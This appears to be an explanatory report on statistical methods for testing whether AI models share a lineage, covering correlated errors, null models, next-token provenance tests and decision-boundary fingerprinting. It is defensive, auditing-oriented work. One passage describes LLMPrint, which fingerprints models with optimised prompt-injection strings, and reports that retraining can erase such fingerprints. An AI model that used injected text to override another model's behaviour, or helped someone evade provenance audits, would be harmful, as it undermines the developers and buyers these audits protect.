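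Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.3, the copies' errors correlated at 0.85. At 1.0 the correlation was 0.54, with almost the same accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71% to 62%. Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

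In the same study, the errors of models from different families correlated at about 0.40. So ten copies of one model, each given different instructions, could look like ten models from several companies to someone who saw only the error correlations. A vendor can change both the instructions and the temperature without telling its customers.

Unrelated models can also mislead by giving the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on wrong answers on one leaderboard. On a second, with 349 mostly open models and up to ten answers per question, agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

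Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate what predicts this agreement. On the first leaderboard, predicted agreement was 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they shared a maker. On the second leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared maker added 6.6 and a shared base architecture added 7.6.

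Agreement on errors is therefore some evidence of a shared origin, most clearly among open models with known architectures. The evidence is much weaker on the first leaderboard, which is closer to what a company buying forecasts would face because it includes many competent proprietary models. Two accurate models from rival companies will look more alike than two mediocre ones from the same company, so an auditor should choose control models about as accurate as the systems she suspects.

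### How the null model changes the answer

A null model might allow for other factors besides accuracy. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excess agreement depends on the analyst's choice of null model and of the population of models and questions. Garg also co-wrote the survey by Kim and colleagues, whose data the new paper reanalyses.

Even unconnected systems also tend to fail on the same hard cases, as the missile programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A test whose null model ignores question difficulty will therefore show excess agreement between them.

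To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. It gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They estimated these quantities from the data, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, and correlated the remainders. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty can explain.

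Adding difficulty shrank the excess agreement substantially on both leaderboards. For some pairs of models, a strong positive correlation became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models. If every model in the analysis gets a question wrong, the null model treats the question as hard, even if other developers' models would answer it correctly. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other companies.

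The researchers repeated the test with 57 simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which looked unrelated when compared only with one another. Their similarity became visible only when the analysis included other kinds of programs. An auditor who compares three suspect systems only with one another could likewise mistake a flaw they all inherited for a hard question.

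A null model can also account for too much of the agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model explains it completely. Their proof sorts the questions into hidden types, one for each combination of models getting a question right or wrong, which takes at most 2^m types for m models. Within a type, each model's result is certain, so no correlation remains. This null model is unrealistic, but as Jo and colleagues added more kinds of ability to a realistic one, the remaining correlations also shrank towards zero.

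They advise deciding beforehand, from theory, what the null model may explain, then trying several reasonable versions and investigating if the results differ. A test for common origin should allow for difficulty and ability, but not for family or developer, since those are what it is meant to detect. For example, when Jo and colleagues allowed models two kinds of ability on the second leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters. Neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects accounted for the clusters, which corresponded more closely to shared contributors, model families and development methods. The second "ability" at least partly reflected shared lineage, so a null model that included it would have hidden evidence of common origin.

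The results for the first leaderboard were inconclusive. The models differed in little more than overall accuracy, which could mean that they were independent or that they were all so similar that the data could not reveal the similarity.

### Predicting joint failure from ordinary text

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a September 2026 study, tried to use models' replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts to predict which models would fail together. It covered 38 models, which form 703 pairs, and collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 prompts. The other studies here looked for dependence in answers to the questions of interest.

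The comparison relies on data compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of the two texts joined. The distance between them is

NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If the texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If they had nothing in common, the joined text would need about 900 bytes and the distance would be 1.

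Two texts can also score as similar just because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, the study scrambled the order of the bytes in every reply, measured the distances again, and used regression to subtract whatever the scrambled distances could predict. The remaining distances reflect how each model arranges its text.

The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair, the study counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. It estimated how much agreement to expect by chance from the pair's own error rates and from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched. If each model is wrong 40% of the time, and two wrong answers from other models match half the time, independent models would both be wrong in 0.16 / 0.64 = 25% of the cases in which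 at least one is, and would give the same wrong answer in 12.5% of them. The study counted only agreement above that level as excess. Because the match rate comes from models outside the pair, the pair's own shared mistakes can't raise the level of agreement attributed to ordinary difficulty, although some of the other 36 models may also share an origin.

Pairs of models that arranged their text more differently tended to fail together less. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Average excess agreement fell by about half, from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different group, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

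The scrambling step was essential. Without it, greater distance was associated with slightly more joint failure, so someone who compressed the raw replies could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

With a rank correlation of −0.216, the measure is a weak guide to any one pair, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks. It may help a buyer narrow down a long list of candidate models. The study did not test whether choosing distant models makes a panel more accurate, and it did not check the measure against known lineages. The arrangement of a model's text also depends on its instructions and sampling settings as well as its weights. The method needs long written replies, so an auditor can't apply it to a forecasting product that returns only a probability.

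## Comparing next-word choices: a parentage test on over 600 models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether a suspect model g derives from a candidate parent f. The test uses only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each reply, whereas the compression measure needs long replies.

The test was designed with licence disputes in mind. For example, a startup might download a model that another company spent millions of dollars training, fine-tune it and claim to have trained its own. The same test could help a firm trace models derived from a flawed one. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model should keep many of its parent's next-word choices.

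### From prompts to a verdict

Nikolić and colleagues had five popular language models write the prompts, which are incomplete sentences of five to twenty words. For example, "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate" could continue with "operation", "procedure" or "surgery". A prompt such as "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it with "be".

Each model receives the same T prompts, and the auditor records the token it considers most likely to come next. If a service picks its words partly at random, she can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent first token. The agreement between f and g is the share of prompts on which their tokens match:

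μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

This figure means little by itself. In the larger of the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the base models, which are the ones they treated as trained from scratch, agreed with one another on 33% of prompts on average. The auditor therefore also measures the agreement μᵢ between g and each control model cᵢ. For every control, the test has a null and an alternative hypothesis:

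**H₀ⁱ: μ ≤ μᵢ**

**H₁ⁱ: μ > μᵢ**

For each control i, the null hypothesis is that g agrees with f no more than with i. The test identifies f as the parent only if it rejects this hypothesis for every control.

Nikolić and colleagues use a z-test, which measures the gap between two proportions in standard errors. In its usual form,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √[2p(1 − p)/T]

where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Each z gives a p-value, and the Holm–Bonferroni method then corrects for making several comparisons. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until it compares the largest with 0.05. If any p-value exceeds its limit, the test returns no parentage.

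This correction is stricter than necessary. It guards against one lucky result among many, but f has to beat every control, so one lucky result can't produce an accusation. Using a limit of 0.05 for each comparison would already keep the risk of wrongly concluding that f beats them all to about 5%. That 5% doesn't cover every false accusation, because g may really agree most with f for some reason other than descent.

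### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to a suspect model, a candidate parent and four controls. The candidate parent picks the same next word as the suspect on 450 of them.

| Control | Prompts matching the suspect | z | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 290 | 7.41 | below 0.0001 | 0.0125 |
| C | 330 | 5.50 | below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
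| B | 360 | 4.10 | below 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| A | 400 | 2.26 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

Every p-value is below its limit, so the test declares the candidate to be the parent. Only control A came close to preventing this.

Suppose she adds a fifth control, E, that matches the suspect on 430 prompts. The gap between 45% and 43% gives z = 0.90 and a p-value of 0.18, which is above 0.05, so the verdict changes to no parentage. If she then runs 10,000 prompts on the same models and all the percentages stay the same, z against control E rises to 2.85, the p-value falls to 0.002, and the verdict changes back to parentage.

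### Results on two collections of models

Nikolić and colleagues took their models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For the first collection, they picked ten well-known base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (weights) and ten fine-tuned descendants of each. They deliberately included pairs of similar base models from Meta, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. For the second, they started with the 1,000 most downloaded models with under a billion parameters and removed those that were not in English or seemed poorly trained. This left 57 base models and 383 known parent–child pairs. Together the collections contained over 600 models, the smallest with 30 million parameters.

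In the main experiments, the auditor has no particular parent in mind. The test finds the base model that agrees most with the suspect model and checks whether it beats all the others. Precision is the share of the test's parentage claims that are correct. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true parents it finds.

| Prompts | First collection: precision | First collection: recall | Second collection: precision | Second collection: recall |
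|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% on the first collection and 82% on the second, and Nikolić and colleagues put precision at 90% to 95%. The choice of prompts mattered little, as recall varied by no more than three percentage points across five random sets of 1,000.

Precision falls as the number of prompts rises, which is unusual for a statistical test. The true parent was the model most similar to the suspect in 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second. With few prompts, the gap between the two models most similar to the suspect is often too small to be significant, and the test identifies no parent. More prompts make smaller gaps significant, so the test identifies more true parents but also more wrong models in the cases where another model is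 closer to the suspect. Recall cannot exceed 93% and 89%, however many prompts are used.

The high precision partly reflects how Nikolić and colleagues built the collections. In the first, every suspect's real parent was among the ten candidates, so the test could go wrong only by naming another candidate or none. The results therefore give little indication of how often the test would wrongly name a parent for a model trained from scratch. The second collection included models with no known parent, but its labels were less reliable. When the uploader hadn't named a model's parent, Nikolić and colleagues inferred one from the model's name, description or weights. A heavily altered model with a concealed parent could easily have been labelled independent, and such models are probably the hardest to detect.

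Precision came close to 100% when the researchers gave the test one suspected parent at a time. But they made the false pairs by matching each descendant with a randomly chosen wrong parent, which seldom resembled it. By their formula, a test with 90% precision when choosing among 57 candidates would reach 99.8% on these pairs, because the random wrong parent is seldom the one the test would have mistakenly chosen. In a real dispute, people suspect a particular model because it already looks similar, so the near-perfect figure is too optimistic.

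An auditor who pays for each query can use fewer prompts if she selects them well. From every 64 prompts they generated, Nikolić and colleagues kept the one that best separated the base models. This reduced the agreement between the two most similar base models from 64% to 16%, and 500 selected prompts did about as well as 3,000 random ones. But the selected prompts are no longer an independent random sample, so the test loses its formal 5% limit. A second method, which stopped querying unpromising base models early, worked less well. On the first collection, it cut the average number of queries to each base model from 1,000 to 605, but recall dropped from 86% to 63%.

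### Why the choice of controls decides the result

The verdict depends on the control that agrees most with the suspect, as control E showed. Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls that match the candidate parent's subject and abilities as closely as possible but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. If the candidate parent is a French-language model that writes Python, the best controls would be other French-language models that write Python.

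Controls that are too different make false accusations more likely. Two medical models may continue a sentence about surgery in the same way because both learned from medical texts. If the controls are all general-purpose models, that ordinary similarity will look like descent. Controls that are too close can hide a real relationship. If one of them secretly derives from the candidate parent, it may match the suspect almost as often as the parent does.

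Nikolić and colleagues used all the base models in each collection as controls, without matching them to suspects. That worked because the sets were large and varied. When they used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the first collection and below 10% on the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. Four random controls would seldom include a suitable comparison for such specialised models.

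Nikolić and colleagues treated both GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 as independent base models, although DistilGPT2 is a smaller model trained on GPT-2's outputs. For an auditor who counts distillation as lineage, DistilGPT2 would be a poor control for GPT-2. Some separately trained base models were also hard to tell apart. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium, two sizes of the same design, agreed on 64% of prompts, nearly twice the average.

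Before testing the suspect, an auditor can look for such problems by measuring how often the controls agree with the candidate parent and with one another. She can also repeat the test, leaving out a different control each time. If the verdict depends on a single control, she needs to find out more about that model's history.

### Descent from an ancestor nobody listed

The test can also identify the wrong parent when the real one is missing from the list. Suppose two vendors fine-tune the same private model X, and each vendor's training independently changes the next token on 30% of prompts. Both models still give X's token on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of prompts. That is well above the average for base models in the second collection, so if X is not on the list, the test will probably identify one vendor's model as the parent of the other's. Including X would prevent this error, because X matches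 the suspect on 70% of prompts and would rank first.

Two products that descend from one model don't give a buyer independent opinions, whether one was derived from the other or both came from a third model. The difference is serious for the vendors, because one of them is accused of copying a model it may never have seen. The test can establish only that the suspect is more similar to the other vendor's model than to any of the controls.

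*Independence Tests for Language Models* tests the null hypothesis that two models' weights are independent, so it doesn't need to identify a parent. A rejection could mean that one model derives from the other or that both derive from a third. But the paper defines independence only by the random weights from which each model's training began, so a model trained on another's outputs still counts as independent of it.

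A suspect may also have several ancestors on the list, for example when a developer fine-tunes a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* criticises tests that can name only one ancestor, and proposes a test that returns a set of them. The test checks whether the candidate closest to the suspect is significantly closer than the average candidate. If so, it moves that candidate into the set and repeats the check on the rest, until no remaining candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

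The procedure's main guarantee limits the risk of leaving out a true ancestor, provided that ancestor is among the candidates. It offers weaker protection against including unrelated models. The null hypothesis is that the remaining candidates are all equally distant from the suspect, but unrelated models seldom are. With enough prompts, the procedure could add unrelated models just because they are slightly closer to the suspect than the rest.

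### Which model came first

The agreement between f and g is the same in both directions. Swapping their roles changes only the controls' scores, so the test may well identify each model as the parent of the other. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only base models as candidate parents, which fixed the direction before the test began.

Adding a third related model doesn't show which model is the parent either. Suppose P and Q agree on 60% of prompts, Q and R agree on 60%, and P and R agree on 45%. Q is evidently between the other two. It could be the parent of both, but the same figures could arise if Q came from P and R came from Q, or if Q came from R and P came from Q.

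Release dates may rule out some of these histories, although a company can train a model long before releasing it. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues test whether a model descends from a particular training run by using the order of that run's training data. Only a later model can inherit traces of that order.

### Prompts built to draw out a chosen word

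Random prompts reveal a model's ordinary preferences, many of which unrelated models share. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* instead builds prompts around preferences peculiar to one model. Its method, LLMPrint, uses prompt injection, which means giving a model text that overrides its normal behaviour and makes it do a different task. Here the task is harmless and is used only to identify the model.

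LLMPrint starts with two words from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and an instruction to output a random word. It then adds a string of twenty tokens and alters them over 1,000 rounds until the base model assigns a slightly higher probability to one word than the other and little probability to anything else. The small margin makes this preference unlikely to appear in an unrelated model by chance. Keeping the probability of other words low helps the preference survive fine-tuning.

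LLMPrint repeats this for 300 word pairs, and the auditor counts how many preferences the suspect shares with the base model. With black-box access, she determines each preference by sending the prompt 100 times and recording which of the two words comes up more often.

To decide how much agreement is suspicious, LLMPrint runs the same prompts on 13 control models and sets the threshold at their mean score plus 1.64 standard deviations. If unrelated models' scores follow a bell curve, 5% of them will exceed this threshold. Thirteen controls are too few to check that assumption. A p-value can be calculated without assuming a bell curve by counting the controls that score at least as high as the suspect, but even if none do, the p-value is 1/14, or about 0.07.

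The measured error rates were nevertheless good. The main evaluation covered five base models with up to 8 billion parameters, 463 fine-tuned or similarly trained descendants, and 230 compressed ones. With black-box access, LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of descendants, depending on the base model and the kind of change, and its false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. It also detected 64 of 70 models that developers had made by merging a base model with others. The descendants it missed had often lost much of their ability. The missed descendants of one Mistral model, for instance, scored about 20 percentage points lower than their parent on a general knowledge test.

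Although the false positive rates come from hundreds of tests, they cover only four unrelated lineages for each base model, because the unrelated suspects all descended from the other four base models. A competitor's model from a lineage outside the evaluation might behave differently.

LLMPrint also requires the base model's weights to build its prompts. Building them takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and testing a suspect model then takes 30,000 black-box queries. The test by Nikolić and colleagues requires only outputs from every model, with at most a few thousand queries to each. An outside auditor can therefore use it on two commercial models without their weights, but only if both services return text and not just a probability.

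An LLMPrint auditor must also keep her prompts secret. When an evader knew the prompts and word pairs, further training removed the fingerprint from every suspect that LLMPrint had previously detected. When the evader knew only the general idea of the method, LLMPrint still detected 97% of those suspects.

Neither test works well when the two models receive the same question in different formats. A base model continues an unfinished sentence, while a chat product wraps the text in its own template and may respond with a clarifying question. In *Stemma*'s later benchmark, where many pairs had this difference in format, both tests did no better than chance at recognising descendants of base models.

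## Switch-point tests: comparing where two systems change their decision

Two credit systems will both refuse an applicant with large debts and no income, and both approve one who earns ten times what he wants to borrow. Any sensible lender would do the same, so agreement on such cases is weak evidence of a common origin. Each system switches from refusing to approving somewhere between these extremes, and a sensible lender could put the switch at an income of $49,000, $52,400 or $55,000. If two systems switch at almost the same income for one applicant after another, that is stronger evidence of a common origin.

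In a switch-point test, the auditor varies one input until a system's decision changes, repeats this for many cases, and checks whether two systems' switch points are closer together than those of unrelated systems. Researchers mostly call this decision-boundary fingerprinting. For a model that gives each possible decision a probability, *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the boundary as the inputs at which two or more decisions tie for the highest probability, so a switch point lies on the boundary.

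### Two credit systems and 200 applicants

In this invented example, an auditor suspects that vendors A and B sell the same credit system. She writes 200 applicant profiles with different debts, loan sizes, job histories and missed payments. She varies only the income within each profile.

For one profile, A refuses at $20,000 and approves at $120,000, so the switch point lies within that $100,000 range. Bisection finds it by testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the decision changes. A approves at $70,000 and refuses at $45,000, so the switch point lies between those two amounts, and the next query is at $57,500. Each query halves the range, so after ten queries it is $100,000 / 2¹⁰, or about $98, wide. Here it runs from $52,324 to $52,422. Including the two queries at the ends of the original range, each profile takes 12 queries, so 200 profiles take 2,400 queries per system.

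Bisection assumes that the decision changes only once. A system built on a language model might approve at $50,000, refuse at $52,000 and approve again at $54,000, and bisection would find only one of these changes. Testing a few evenly spaced incomes first will reveal wide reversals but not narrow ones.

The auditor then measures the same 200 profiles on three control systems, C, D and E.

| Pair | Median gap between switch points | Profiles with a gap under $200 |
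|---|---|---|
| A and B | $140 | 124 |
| A and C | $2,700 | 8 |
| A and D | $3,400 | 6 |
| A and E | $2,200 | 10 |

Correlating the switch points would have distinguished systems related to A from unrelated ones much less clearly than the gaps do. Every system requires more income from applicants with more debt, so all the switch points rise and fall together. If this shared pattern has a standard deviation of $15,000 across the profiles, and each system independently departs from it by about $2,800, the switch points of two unrelated systems correlate at 15,000² / (15,000² + 2,800²), or about 0.97.

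The gap between A and B is striking, but with only three controls, the p-value can't be below 1/4. The 200 profiles don't lower this limit, because they all test the same few systems.

Two systems can also have close switch points for innocent reasons. If a law caps debt at 40% of income, every system that applies the cap will switch at an income of $50,000 for an applicant with debts of $20,000. The auditor can spot this because the controls' switch points will coincide too, and can then drop those profiles. Shared training data is harder to rule out. Many credit scorecards use logistic regression, a simple statistical method that normally has a single best fit to a given set of data. Two vendors who applied it to the same loan records and the same inputs would get the same switch points without either copying the other. The best controls would therefore use the same method and similar data.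 A vendor's own rules or recalibration can also hide a real relationship by moving every switch point.

### Forecasts and random answers

For a forecasting system, the auditor can vary a stated fact until the system's probability crosses 50%. She might describe an election, vary a candidate's lead in the final polls between −10 and +10 points, and ask how likely the candidate is to win. Halving the range eight times locates the crossing to within 0.1 points.

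This simple version is a poor test, because almost any forecaster will cross 50% near a lead of zero. Adding conflicting evidence makes the crossing point more arbitrary. If the polls overstated the candidate's party by four points at the last election, a forecaster has to decide how much of that error to expect again. Sensible systems could cross anywhere between zero and four points, so a close match across many such questions is better evidence of a common origin.

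Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may produce 46% one time and 55% the next. Near the switch point, a single answer is almost a coin toss, and one wrong answer in a bisection search permanently excludes the true switch point. If a credit system approves an applicant 60% of the time at some income, a single query returns a denial 40% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 queries still returns a denial about 17% of the time.

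If the system returns a probability, the auditor can average repeated forecasts. With a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between repeats, the average of 16 forecasts has a standard error of 6/√16 = 1.5 points. If the probability rises by 5 points for each extra point of polling lead, the switch point is uncertain by 1.5/5 = 0.3 points of lead, so searching to within 0.1 would waste queries.

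Asking every question twenty times would raise the number of queries in the credit example from 2,400 per system to 48,000. The auditor can avoid most of the extra queries by repeating only those near the switch point, since the others nearly always get the same answer. She should also measure each system twice. If A and B differ no more than two measurements of A do, the test cannot tell them apart. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking whether an online service runs the model its operator advertises, likewise bases its decision rule on how much the reference model varies between runs.

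### Probes close to an image classifier's boundary

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) divides any fingerprinting method into three parts: how to choose the inputs, how to summarise the answers, and how to decide whether one model is a copy of another. The choice of inputs matters most for switch-point tests. An auditor who has a model's weights doesn't need to vary incomes by hand, because she can calculate which inputs lie near its decision boundaries.

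Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, did this for image classifiers. Such a classifier gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. To make a probe, IPGuard starts with an image that the classifier gives label i, picks another label j, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

max(0, Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + max(0, Zₜ − Zᵢ)

Here Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the scores of the two labels, and Zₜ is the highest score among the others. The first term reaches zero when j outscores i by at least k. The second reaches zero when i scores at least as high as every label other than j. The finished image therefore lies just across the boundary between i and j. IPGuard makes 100 such images and records the classifier's label for each. A suspect classifier's matching rate is the share of these images to which it gives the recorded label.

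Cao and colleagues modified their classifiers by fine-tuning them, retraining them from the existing weights, or removing some of the weights. They compared these derived classifiers with ones they had trained separately or downloaded.

| Image collection | Derived classifiers | Their matching rates | Unrelated classifiers | Their matching rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 15 | 71–100% | 80 | 0–9% |
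| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 14 | 99–100% | 80 | 0–2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 10 | 90–100% | 10 | 0–1% |

The most useful controls were 50 networks for each of the CIFAR collections, with the same design and training data as the original classifier but different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, these networks and the original all labelled at least 91% of the test images correctly, so each must have agreed with the original on at least 82% of those images. On the 100 probes, none agreed with it on more than 9%. Shared data and design had produced mostly the same answers on ordinary images but different decision boundaries. This is reassuring for tests on neural networks, whose training can reach many different solutions, but it doesn't carry over to logistic regression.

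The very low matching rates depend partly on how IPGuard makes its probes. The most effective version pushed a training image towards the label that the classifier considered least likely. The changes were small, so an unrelated network probably still recognised the original object. The original classifier's label for the probe was therefore a mistake that its descendants inherited and other networks did not make.

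No unrelated classifier came near the matching rates of the derived ones, but zero false alarms among 80 classifiers is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. For the ten ImageNet controls, the limit is about 26%. The derived classifiers had also changed little, since Cao and colleagues stopped removing weights once accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. They did not test distillation, which they suggested a thief might use to escape detection.

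### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, came closer to the credit example by measuring where each classifier changes its label. They started with ordinary training images instead of images near the boundary. For each one, they calculated a direction of pixel changes that would quickly alter the source model's output. They moved the image in that direction, much as the credit example varies income, until the source changed its label. Then they measured how far they had to move it in the same direction before the suspect did.

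An image counts as a match only if both models give it the same label before the change and the same label after it. If M is the share of images that match, and d is the average gap between the two models' distances on those images, the closeness score is

s = (1 − d) × M

Distances are capped at 1. If 80 of 100 images match and the average distance is 0.05, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. An average distance of 0.05 lowers the score by only 5%, so the matching rate affects the score more unless the distances are large.

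Tang and colleagues removed images that led to uninformative parts of the boundary. They fine-tuned or otherwise lightly modified the source model and dropped any image that no longer matched, because that part of the boundary moved too easily. They also trained unrelated models and dropped images that matched on those, because almost any model would have the same boundary there. From the rest, they picked the 100 images that differed most from one another.

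With a threshold of 0.35, chosen using 24 models, the method correctly classified 193 of 198 other pairs (97%). It correctly classified all 72 unrelated pairs and recognised every model that had been fine-tuned, pruned, compressed, retrained for a new task or hardened against manipulated images. The five errors were all among the 14 distilled models.

If a company distils a rival's model through an online service, the student would probably inherit even less of the boundary. Tang and colleagues trained each student to imitate the source's intermediate layers, which required both models to have the same structure, but an outsider sees only the final outputs.

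When Tang and colleagues ran IPGuard on the same models, it identified none of the 14 distilled models and 18 of the 28 pruned ones. They tuned the threshold for their own method but used 0.5 for all the older ones, so the comparison favours theirs. Lowering the threshold wouldn't necessarily help, though. ModelDiff, another older method, identified all 14 distilled models but also wrongly flagged 51 of the 72 unrelated pairs as related.

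For a buyer, their experiment on sibling models may matter more than the headline accuracy. They modified each of two source models in seven ways and compared the 14 resulting models with one another. Pairs of siblings, which came from the same source, scored lower than a parent paired with its direct descendant, but clearly higher than pairs from different sources. An auditor could therefore detect that two vendors' products share an ancestor she has never seen. To use the method as published, however, she would need one vendor's weights and training images.

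### How a reply changes with the wording

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can answer the same question in many ways. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, doesn't need labels because it compares how two models' replies change when a prompt is reworded. In the credit example, this would be like comparing how steeply the chance of approval rises with income, instead of the income at which it crosses 50%.

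The reasoning starts from one small unit of a neural network, with output Y = f(WX + K), where X is the input, W is a weight, K is a constant and f is a curved function. The slope of the output is

dY/dX = W × f′(WX + K)

The slope is multiplied by the weight W, while the output depends on W only through f, which can map different values to nearly the same result. *Reading Between the Lines* proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the slope of such a unit carries more than four times as much information about W as the output does. A language model has an enormous number of these units in many layers, so the proof is a reason to try slopes but doesn't guarantee that they will work.

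ZeroPrint takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. A separate program converts every prompt and reply into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and ZeroPrint averages the numbers for the 20 replies. It then estimates a table of slopes J that best satisfies

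change in reply ≈ J × change in prompt

The similarity score is the correlation between two models' tables. Each table has almost 590,000 entries (768 × 768), which ZeroPrint estimates from only four changes of wording per prompt. The estimates depend heavily on a statistical penalty that keeps the entries small.

On LeafBench, a collection of 149 models, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and detected 36.6% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. It did better than the other black-box methods in the comparison, but REEF, which needs the models' internal values, reached an AUC of 0.896. *SetPrint* (2026), which also compares how responses change, reports the best scores on LeafBench among the training-free black-box methods it tested.

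The ZeroPrint experiments also show how much randomness in the answers can weaken a test. With one reply per prompt instead of 20, the AUC fell to 0.607. More than 20 replies brought no clear improvement, but increasing the number of reworded variants from four to 14 raised the AUC to 0.778. Once the auditor has averaged out most of the noise, new probes help more than further repeats.

### Turning open answers into decisions

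*Stemma* makes language models comparable with classifiers by asking them multiple-choice questions. The auditor records only which option a model chose, regardless of how it worded its reply. The questions on which it chooses the same option form a decision region. Other rules for sorting replies would work in principle, such as recording whether a forecast is above or below 50%.

Stemma builds a fingerprint of a source model using 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam-style questions with four options each. Language models tend to favour certain letters or positions, so Stemma asks each question four times, rotating the options so that each answer appears once under each letter.

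It then keeps only questions that the source gets wrong, since unrelated models share many right answers. The source must choose the same wrong answer in at least three of the four rotations (stability), and that answer must on average be at least as probable as its strongest rival (robustness). An unrelated background model, normally Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, must choose that answer in no more than one of the four rotations (specificity).

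Stemma ranks the remaining questions by

score = r − 0.5b

where r measures how strongly the source prefers its wrong answer and b measures how often the background model chooses it. Both are in standard deviations from the average of the remaining questions, and r can't go above 2 or below −2. Suppose one question has r = 1.5 and b = −0.5, which gives a score of 1.75. On another question, the source's preference is three standard deviations above average, which counts as r = 2, but b is 1, so the score is only 1.5. The first question ranks higher because its wrong answer is less common elsewhere. The 40 questions with the highest scores become the probes.

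Before testing a suspect, Stemma tries six prompt formats on 100 other questions and picks the one that most reliably produces a readable choice. It then asks the suspect the 40 probe questions in all four rotations, which gives 160 answers. The alignment score A is the share of these answers that match the source's wrong answer:

A = matching answers / (40 × 4)

If 112 answers match, A is 0.70. A reply from which Stemma can't extract a choice counts as a mismatch.

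In a test with three of Alibaba's Qwen models, using selected questions instead of random ones made the related model easier to distinguish from the unrelated one. The source was Qwen-2.5-7B, the related model was its instruction-tuned version, and the unrelated model was Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random questions, the related model made the same choice as the source 32 times and the unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is the number expected from choosing at random.

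### Error rates on 770 pairs

*Stemma*'s main test used 56 public models in seven groups. Each group contained a base model, its instruction-tuned version and six other variants, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed models. The base and instruction-tuned models served as sources, and *Stemma* compared each of these 14 with all 55 other models. Of the 770 pairs, 98 came from the same group and 672 from different groups. Three of the groups were Qwen models, whose similar designs and training methods made the test harder.

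Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) at a 1% false positive rate. The same experiment measured how much each step in choosing the probes contributed.

| How Stemma chose its 40 probes | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| At random from the source's wrong answers | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| At random from those that passed the three tests | 0.948 | 67.4% |
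| By rank | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Restricting the questions to those answered incorrectly tripled the detection rate, and the remaining steps then doubled it. Changing the background model made little difference, with detection rates between 85.7% and 89.8%, but the rate fell to 58.2% when the probes came from CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

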